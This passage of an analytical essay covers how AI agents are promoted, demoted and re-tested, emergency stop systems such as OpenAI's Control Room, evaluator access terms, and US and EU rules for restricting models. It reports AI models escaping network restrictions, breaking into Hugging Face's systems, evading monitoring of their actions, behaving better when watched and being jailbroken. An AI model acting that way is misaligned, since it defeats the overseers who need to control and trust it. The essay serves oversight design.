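The simplest trigger for re-testing is elapsed time. OpenAI's governance framework commits the company to decide every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, but doesn't require it to test them again. OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The first exception is the weakest, because a better scaffold can make a model more capable without changing its weights, and OpenAI might not notice this without testing.

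A change to the system can also trigger a review. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counted better training methods as well as more computing power. Staff could estimate it before running any dangerous-capability tests. But it covered only changes to the model, so giving the software company's coding agent a password to the live database wouldn't have triggered a review. Anthropic has since replaced this trigger with its regular Risk Reports. OpenAI's framework covers more kinds of change, calling for an updated report if further training materially changes a model's capabilities, or if new uses or connections to OpenAI's own systems materially increase the risk.

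A serious incident is a third trigger in the same framework. OpenAI must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think an incident has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Developers should also count near misses, because an agent that tried to delete a database and failed because the command timed out reveals as much about its behavior as one that succeeded.

The fourth trigger is accumulated evidence. Earned-autonomy schemes, for example, promote agents based on their record at work. AWS scores an agent on its last 50 actions. By the rule of three, even 50 actions without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, which is far too high for unattended work on live systems.

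Incidents mostly lead to demotion, so a scheme that reacts only to incidents will correct some cases where a system was given too much permission, but almost none where it was given too little. Promotions depend mainly on scheduled reviews and a longer track record.

### A promotion test for the coding agent

The software company could decide whether to move its agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3 by counting the proposed changes that would have done harm if released. It might call an agent unfit if 1% of its runs produce such a change, and fit if only 0.1% do. The company accepts a 1% chance of promoting an unfit agent and a 5% chance of refusing a fit one.

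With the number of runs fixed in advance, the company would need about 1,000, and would promote the agent if it had no more than three failures. A sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, usually needs fewer. The company updates a score after every run and stops once the score reaches either of two limits:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{clean run:}\quad & \ln\frac{0.999}{0.99} = +0.00905\\
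\text{failure:}\quad & \ln\frac{0.001}{0.01} = -2.303\\
\text{promote at:}\quad & \ln\frac{0.95}{0.01} = 4.554\\
\text{refuse at:}\quad & \ln\frac{0.05}{0.99} = -2.986
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two lines compare how likely each result is from a fit agent and from an unfit one. Both kinds of agent usually produce clean runs, so a clean run is only weak evidence of fitness. An unfit agent is ten times as likely to fail, and one failure offsets the evidence from about 254 clean runs. The last two lines come from the error rates the company has chosen to accept.

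| Record | Result |
|---|---|
| No failures | Promotion after 504 clean runs |
| One failure | Promotion after 758 clean runs |
| Two failures, with fewer than 179 clean runs before the second | Refusal |
| Two failures, with at least 179 clean runs before the second | The trial continues; promotion after 1,013 clean runs if there are no more failures |

At 40 proposed changes a day, 504 runs would take 13 working days. A fit agent has about a 60% chance of completing them without a failure, and an unfit one has a 0.6% chance.

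The company could instead promote any agent that completes 459 runs without a failure. This simpler rule would also limit wrong promotions to 1%, but it would refuse 37% of fit agents because of a single unlucky run. The sequential test avoids most of these wrong refusals by letting an agent make up for one failure with a longer record.

The test is useful only if the company defines fitness well. An agent that fails in 0.1% of runs and does 200 tasks a day will fail about once every five days. This might be acceptable if each release can reach only 1% of customers, but not if one failure could delete all the customers' data. The two error limits also don't cover agents whose failure rates fall between the two chosen rates. An agent that fails in 0.4% of runs could easily pass or fail the test.

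#### What would invalidate the result

Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes that runs are independent. If the company's work came in batches of ten nearly identical bug fixes, and the agent handled the fixes in each batch either all well or all badly, an unfit agent would have roughly a 60% chance of a clean record over 504 runs.

It also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they caught only half, an unfit agent would have an 8% chance of completing 504 runs with no recorded failure, instead of 0.6%. Before relying on the test, the company could use the deliberately bad proposals described earlier to estimate the share of failures that reviewers miss.

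Behaviour must also stay the same throughout the trial and after promotion. If the model version changes halfway through, the first half of the record describes a different agent. Even with the same version, the agent might act differently once nobody reviews its changes or once it receives harder work, and the test can't detect a difference that appears only at Tier 3.

An unfit agent that gets a fresh score after every refusal has up to a 1% chance of promotion each time, and up to about a 10% chance over ten attempts. The company should therefore give a refused agent another trial only after a meaningful change, and should count earlier refusals when it sets the new limits.

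### Slow promotion and immediate demotion

The sequential test covers a single promotion, but an agent in continuous use also needs a rule for promoting and demoting it as its condition changes. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) study one such rule, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), which promotes agents slowly and demotes them immediately after a sharp decline.

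TRAP first calculates a readiness score from three estimates between 0 and 1:

$$g = 0.5T + 0.3S - 0.2R$$

Here $T$ is current trust in the agent, $S$ is the stability of its operation and $R$ is the risk in its surroundings. Boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the score into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. At each interval, TRAP applies the first of these rules that fits:

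1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, lower the agent at once to the level that matches its readiness, unless it is already at or below that level.
2. If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, add one to a counter. When the counter reaches three, promote the agent by one level and reset the counter.
3. Otherwise, keep the level and reset the counter.

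An agent with trust of 0.7, stability of 0.8 and risk of 0.2 has a readiness of 0.55, which matches level 3. If those values change suddenly to 0.4, 0.65 and 0.7, readiness drops to 0.255 and TRAP moves the agent straight to level 1. To return to level 2, the agent needs a readiness of 0.40 or higher for three intervals in a row.

If the same decline were spread over six intervals, readiness would fall by about 0.05 in each one. The first rule would never apply, and the agent would stay at level 3 even though its readiness matched level 1.

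#### Results on simulated declines

Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with other rules on 100 simulated histories, each 100 intervals long. Readiness declined from interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. They counted how many of those 20 intervals an agent spent at a higher level than its readiness supported. The symmetric rule in the table requires three consecutive readings to move an agent up or down.

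| How the decline arrived | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

TRAP was by far the best of the three after a sudden decline, but after a gradual one it was about as bad as never changing the level. It demoted agents in only four of the 100 histories when the decline took five intervals, and in none when it took ten or 20. The totals are smaller for slower declines only because readiness takes longer to fall below the agent's level.

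An agent's performance could easily get worse gradually. A company might give it slightly harder work every week, or its instructions might become outdated as the code changes. TRAP would keep the agent at the same level throughout, and a manager could mistake that for evidence that nothing was wrong.

After a sudden decline, TRAP began promoting agents again 10.7 intervals into the recovery on average, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. Part of this lead may arise because TRAP often leaves an agent at a lower level, from which the next level up requires less readiness. An earlier first promotion doesn't mean the agent regains its full authority sooner. A larger share of TRAP's promotions during recovery also came while trust was below the study's own benchmark of 0.60 (55.5%, against 48.0% for the symmetric rule).

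The simulation used no real agents or permissions. Shihab and colleagues generated the trust, stability and risk values at random within set ranges, and took the weights and thresholds from their earlier work without calibrating them. They measured excess authority against the same readiness score that TRAP uses, so the results don't establish that agents would do less harm. But the failure after a gradual decline follows from the rule itself, so it would occur with any agent whose score fell slowly enough.

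#### Identical condition, different authority

An agent's level under TRAP also depends on its history. Shihab and colleagues constructed histories that ended with identical trust, stability and risk. In all 50 conditions they examined, agents could still end three levels apart. In one condition, readiness was 0.536, which matches level 3. An agent that arrived at level 3 stayed there, but one that arrived at level 0 remained at 0.

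If conditions then stayed the same, TRAP's rules would shrink this gap. The lower agent would reach level 2 within six intervals but go no further, because promotion to level 3 requires a readiness of 0.55. At a lower readiness, the gap can be larger and permanent. An agent at level 4 whose readiness slowly fell to 0.19 would keep level 4 indefinitely, while one that started at 0.19 would stay at level 0.

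Some dependence on history is reasonable, because an agent's record is evidence about how it will behave. An agent with 10,000 clean runs deserves more authority than a new one that looks the same today. But TRAP's gaps in authority can arise merely because one agent declined slowly and another started low, regardless of the quality of their records. The agent with more authority may then be the one that has been getting worse.

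### Fallbacks, expiry and supervised trials

Shihab and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, adding a fallback that depends on how low readiness is as well as how fast it falls. The symmetric rule already works roughly this way, and it demoted agents in at least 97 of the 100 histories at every speed of decline. A combined rule could keep TRAP's immediate response to a sharp drop and also demote an agent whose readiness had been below its level for three intervals.

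For the coding agent, the company could count failures instead of using the readiness score. One simple rule is to demote the agent after two failures within any 100 consecutive runs. On average, this would catch an agent with a 1% failure rate after about 260 runs. It would wrongly demote an agent with a 0.1% failure rate about once in 11,600 runs, or every 58 days at 200 runs a day. Requiring three failures would reduce wrong demotions but take longer to catch an unfit agent.

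#### Expiry

A tier can also expire on a set date unless the company renews it. If the company misses a review, the agent loses some permissions, so the people who depend on the agent have a reason to make sure the review happens. Under OpenAI's six-monthly rule, by contrast, an old safety report stands unless the company decides to update it.

The right interval between tests depends on how quickly the old evidence loses value. In the earlier example, Tier 3 access was worthwhile only if the chance that the agent was unfit was below 5%. If that chance was 1% at promotion and rose by one percentage point a month as small changes built up, the company would need new evidence within four months.

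Expiry should always lead to the more cautious default. For a trust tier, this means narrower permissions. For a capability tier, a finding that a model is below a dangerous threshold should expire, and the developer should then apply the stricter safeguards until it retests the model. Letting the safeguards expire instead would reward a developer for not testing.

The main drawback is that renewals can overload the people who do them. A team with 300 agents whose tiers expire after four months would have to renew about 75 a month. If it could properly test only 20, it would probably approve most of the others without much thought, and the new dates on their files would make old evidence look current. Setting longer intervals for agents that can do little damage would be better than rushing every renewal.

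#### Trials at the next tier

An agent's record at one tier gives limited evidence about the next, so some of the runs in a promotion test should use the new permissions. The company could let the agent release changes itself, but only to 1% of customers and with an engineer watching each release, able to stop it. An unfit agent would average about five failures in 504 runs. If each failure reached 1% of customers, the five together would do roughly a twentieth of the harm of one failure that reached everyone.

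If the engineer stops a harmful release, the company should record a failure for the agent even though no customer noticed anything. Otherwise, the engineer's skill will improve the agent's record and help it qualify to work without an engineer.

The agent may also be more careful while someone is watching. The company could check this by reviewing a random fifth of the releases afterwards, without letting the agent know which ones. Reaching 504 reviewed runs would then take about 2,520 releases, so the evidence would be more realistic but the trial would take longer.

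#### Re-testing after a change

Repeating the whole trial after every change is rarely practical. If the company updated its agent every ten working days, a 13-day trial would never finish before the next update. The company could instead run a short test after each small change and save the full trial for a new model, a new kind of tool, wider credentials or a bad result on the short test.

Past failures are good material for the short test. OpenAI built new evaluations from the misconduct of its model for long tasks, and found that improving results on them also led to safer behaviour in use. This is OpenAI's own account and covers one model, but it is better support than most evaluations have. Such tests can still miss new kinds of failure, so the company should keep adding to them.

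Developers don't always commit to such tests. OpenAI's governance framework says the company "may" run lighter evaluations when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had earlier objected that the company's revised Preparedness Framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Without required tests, a variant can easily keep a permission tier that its behaviour no longer justifies.

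### Emergency demotion

All these rules take days or months to apply, so if an agent is already breaking into another company's systems, the developer has to remove its permissions first and investigate afterwards.

In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its top models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring raised an alert after about 12 minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as it was expected to. More than 90% of the delay in stopping it came after a person had seen the alert.

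OpenAI's safety case covered prevention and detection, but an emergency demotion also needs a person or system with clear authority to act on an alert. If staff had kept to the 30-minute limit that OpenAI set in August, the run would have ended about 42 minutes after the breach began instead of about 165.

OpenAI then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This was a reasonable precaution because the other models relied on the same kind of controls, even if they hadn't necessarily misbehaved. Demoting only the agent that caused the alert would have left others in environments that the developer knew were unsafe.

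#### Control Room

On 9 November, OpenAI announced a system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Control Room gives each job its own identification number. Any job in which a model works as an agent must also have an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the server checks whether Control Room still authorises the job's number. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system withdraws the authorisation, and the server then refuses further requests. Raj reports that the refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the servers keep temporary copies of earlier authorisations to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

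Registration matters because a developer can't demote an agent that it doesn't know is running. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered all training and other model use that involved tools. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that OpenAI now also checks continuously for models running outside Control Room.

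The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives an instruction, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. The Insider reports that the monitor, an AI model, can order a stop without waiting for a person. With this arrangement, the September run could have ended less than 13 minutes after the breach. If a person had taken the full half hour to decide, Control Room's speed would have made little difference.

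Even a stop time of 35 seconds is too long for some permissions. An agent that takes one action a second could take 35 more in that time, and a single action may be enough to delete a live database. Tier 3 therefore still needs caps on each action and a delay before irreversible ones.

Control Room also stops only the model. CIOL points out that the rest of a research job may keep running without the model's output. If the software company's coding agent had already started a program deleting files, cutting off the model wouldn't stop it. The company would also have to cancel the agent's passwords, end its running programs and halt any release in progress. It should rehearse these steps, because stopping a database update halfway could do more damage than letting it finish.

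If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests. According to The Insider, this rule already applied to research on frontier models at launch, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. An attacker or a misbehaving agent therefore can't keep a job going by disabling the system that would stop it. But an ordinary fault can also interrupt a lot of harmless research. That is acceptable in a laboratory, but a hospital that depended on an agent might need it to fall back to a lower tier rather than stop completely.

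False alarms can also trigger automatic stops. If a monitor checks 10,000 jobs a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it will stop ten harmless jobs daily. Staff will tolerate this only if they can restart a job easily, so an alert should lead to a temporary pause. The company should demote the agent only after investigating the cause. According to CIOL, OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were mistakes, and no independent test of Control Room's speed is available.

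#### Restoring permissions

When OpenAI announced the September suspension, it set two conditions for ending it. Staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap, and they had to carry out further attacks on their own defences. Setting these conditions at the start made it harder to end the suspension just because it had become expensive.

Both conditions applied to the models' surroundings, not the models themselves. OpenAI dealt separately with the model responsible for the breach and decided not to resume its training, even though the training process had already correctly penalised the behaviour. An incident can reveal a fault in the agent, its sandbox or both, so repairing the sandbox does not justify restoring an agent that tried to escape from it.

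OpenAI resumed training the other models on 1 October, after adding two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the September access. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself judged these protections sufficient, and that the company admits future models may find other gaps. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the suspension, went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

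The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A system that stops agents within seconds of an alert doesn't help if their actions aren't monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

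## Who assigns a tier and how the decision can be challenged

A developer, an outside evaluator or a government can set or check a tier. Each sees different evidence, gains from different results, and answers to different people. OpenAI, for example, paused training after a model got past its network restrictions, then resumed it on 1 October 2026, relying on its own judgement that its new barriers were sufficient.

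### The developer

The developer has the most information about a model, including its weights, training data, logs of internal use, and records of incidents and near misses. It also has the most to gain from a convenient result. A finding that the model is below a capability threshold saves the company the cost of safeguards, and a higher trust tier lets its staff delegate more work to the model with less checking.

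Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, which the board can reverse.

The advisory group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who kept recommending delay could lose the seat within a year. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the chief executive, but the framework doesn't require it to review any particular decision, and it may have little time to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for example, two days after judging its safeguards sufficient. Leadership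 also has the final say on changes to the framework, so it can change the thresholds it applies.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, and can report suspected violations. Outsiders have no comparable options. Hugging Face couldn't have objected to the permissions of the agents that broke into its systems, because it didn't know about them. Outsiders can go to court afterward, which can make a careless decision expensive but doesn't protect the first victim. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

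### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator has less reason to want a particular result, but it usually depends on the developer for access. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could query the model and read its raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

Time can limit an evaluator as much as access does. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

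In September, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The resulting arrangements differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with offices, company hardware and much the same systems as Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
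| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
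| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and safety case documents | No public results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI hasn't defined | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic gave METR the strongest publication rights. CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Shortly before, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That concern is partly legitimate, since the details that explain a model's risks may also help a competitor copy it.

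Anthropic is also sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights. An evaluator that wants a higher tier has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic, so Anthropic should publish its criteria for promotion before the review ends.

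#### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November, and critics quickly compared them with Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees with the most worrying information from making contact.

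Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and that the three regard the terms as a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI's stated grounds involved sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, current employees may now hesitate to speak to assessors.

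OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

The critics are right that this falls well short of what an employee can see. It is still better than in June, when OpenAI could withhold approval of METR's entire post. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

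None of the five arrangements lets the evaluator assign a tier or block a release. thezvi also points out that none of the four at OpenAI is mainly about whether the company follows its own safety rules. Transluce may come closest, because it intends to run a second assessment with OpenAI in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

### Certificates from a third party

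*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a third party make the decision by issuing the autonomy certificates described earlier. The third party might be a government body such as AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a for-profit company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent acts at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes to the agent or the case. Other developers and their agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

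The software company's Tier 2 coding agent, which needs approval for every change, might hold a certificate at the approver level. The company would have to apply for a new certificate to let the agent release changes unattended at Tier 3.

A certificate lapses when the agent or its environment changes, so the developer would have to repeat the procedure after each change, though the certifier could move faster if the change was minor. This protects against the most common way for a tier to stay in force after its evidence is out of date, but it could be hard to run. If 2,000 companies had certified agents built on the same hosted model, one update to that model would invalidate 2,000 certificates at once. The proposal also sets no expiry date for certificates and no rule for incidents. An agent that deleted a customer's files could keep its certificate as long as nobody changed its configuration.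 The certifier would also depend on the developer to report any change.

The essay's suggested test also has a weakness. Evaluators would first run the agent alone, then add more human help each round until it reached a required success rate. The amount of help it needed would determine its autonomy level. Taken literally, this would assign a low autonomy level to a clumsy agent that never asks before acting, because it needs so much help to succeed. A certifier should also count how often the agent acts without asking when it should ask.

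A refused developer could revise its agent and reapply, but the essay names nobody who could overrule the certifier. It also doesn't say who would choose or pay the certifier, which matters if there are several. Suppose each one wrongly passes an unfit system 20% of the time, as in the earlier example, and their mistakes are independent. A developer who could try five of them in private would have a 67% chance of getting at least one pass ($1 - 0.8^5$). The same risk exists whenever a company chooses its own evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Requiring companies to register every assessment publicly before it starts would remove most of the advantage of trying several evaluators.

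### The US restrictions of June 2026

A government can overrule a developer, but it may know much less about the model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which officials could vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but the government used a different power before that process was ready.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricting two of its models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality at short notice, so it shut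 off both models for everyone. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

#### The evidence for the directive

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the decision to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive told officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Accounts of what the jailbreak achieved differ widely. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that it unlocked the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a request to read some code and fix its flaws,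 which exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. His view gives Anthropic's account some independent support, but the government may have had other evidence. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a single-source report that officials worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

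The two sides may also have applied different standards. Before launch, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic thinks every model is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. If so, every model would fail a standard under which any jailbreak justifies withdrawal, and the standard would not show which models are more dangerous. Trying the same request on several other models would have been a useful test and might have taken an afternoon.

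#### Restored in steps

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but didn't publish evidence. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the more restricted configuration. This makes sense if officials doubted the safeguards, because Fable 5 was for the general public and depended on them. Vetting users can protect a model even when its safeguards are weak.

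The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the government's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found the model to be below the company's own risk threshold but acknowledged unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. The government had previewed the model's abilities but published no finding about them. Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety tests but objected to "the government picking the customers."

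Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with officials on standards for future models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* adds that the company had strengthened its safeguards. Lutnick said the two sides had analysed Fable 5 together, but outsiders can't tell what requirements the models had to meet.

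#### Routes of appeal

Anthropic could apply for a licence from the department that had issued the directive, negotiate, or sue, and it chose to negotiate. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its authority. That argument had some basis, since according to Mondaq the department had said in three published opinions that remote access to cloud software isn't an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's power to remote access. But the directive relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts actions under it from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agency decisions, and this makes such a case harder to bring.

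OpenAI had even less to appeal against, because it had received a request rather than an order. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got access, without a law or a process.

Officials have their own interests in these decisions. They would get much of the blame if an approved model were used in a cyber attack, while customers bear most of the harm when a model is held back wrongly. The administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label it a national security risk, and Trump had floated the idea of the government owning part of leading AI companies. None of this shows that the directive was improper, but without stated reasons, officials couldn't easily dispel the suspicion that it was. Developers may also describe new models' abilities more modestly if they expect to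 be blamed for their warnings. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's technology advisory council, blamed Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos for alarming Washington.

### Classification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets its procedure out in advance. Article 51 creates a higher tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means that their capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in a computer's calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates this as

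$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and cross it.

A developer can calculate this before running any tests, so weak elicitation or sandbagging can't lower the result. But the number is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it doesn't measure whether the model stays within its instructions.

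Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for the higher tier or learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the higher tier. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark results, its data and its number of users.

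A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed, if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

| | US directive, June 2026 | EU classification |
|---|---|---|
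| Basis | A reported jailbreak | Training compute, or a decision under published criteria |
| Reasons | None in the letter | The compute figure, or reasons in the decision |
| Immediate effect | Both models offline | Extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting |
| Earliest change | 14 days for some users, 18 for all | Rebuttal at notification; reassessment of a designation after six months |
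| Review | The same department, or a lawsuit | The Commission, then the EU courts |

The EU procedure is better at giving reasons and allowing review. A provider knows which claim it has to rebut, and doesn't need good relations with a minister to get a hearing. The US government acted much faster, which would have mattered if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials apparently feared. It also reversed its decision faster, but only after talks between senior executives and the commerce secretary, which a small company might have struggled to arrange.

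The comparison is uneven because EU classification doesn't take a model off the market. The Commission can separately require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. Classification is therefore a poor tool for an emergency, but mistakes in it are usually less serious.

The six-month wait is long for this industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks after the first limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a provider might replace a wrongly designated model before it can request reassessment. The wait does stop providers from pressuring officials by filing the same request every month. A better rule might allow earlier requests only when the provider has a substantial new test result.

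Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can also formally ask for a stricter tier by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, which can lead to a designation. In June, the chief executive of Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, passed the warning about Fable 5 to the US government.
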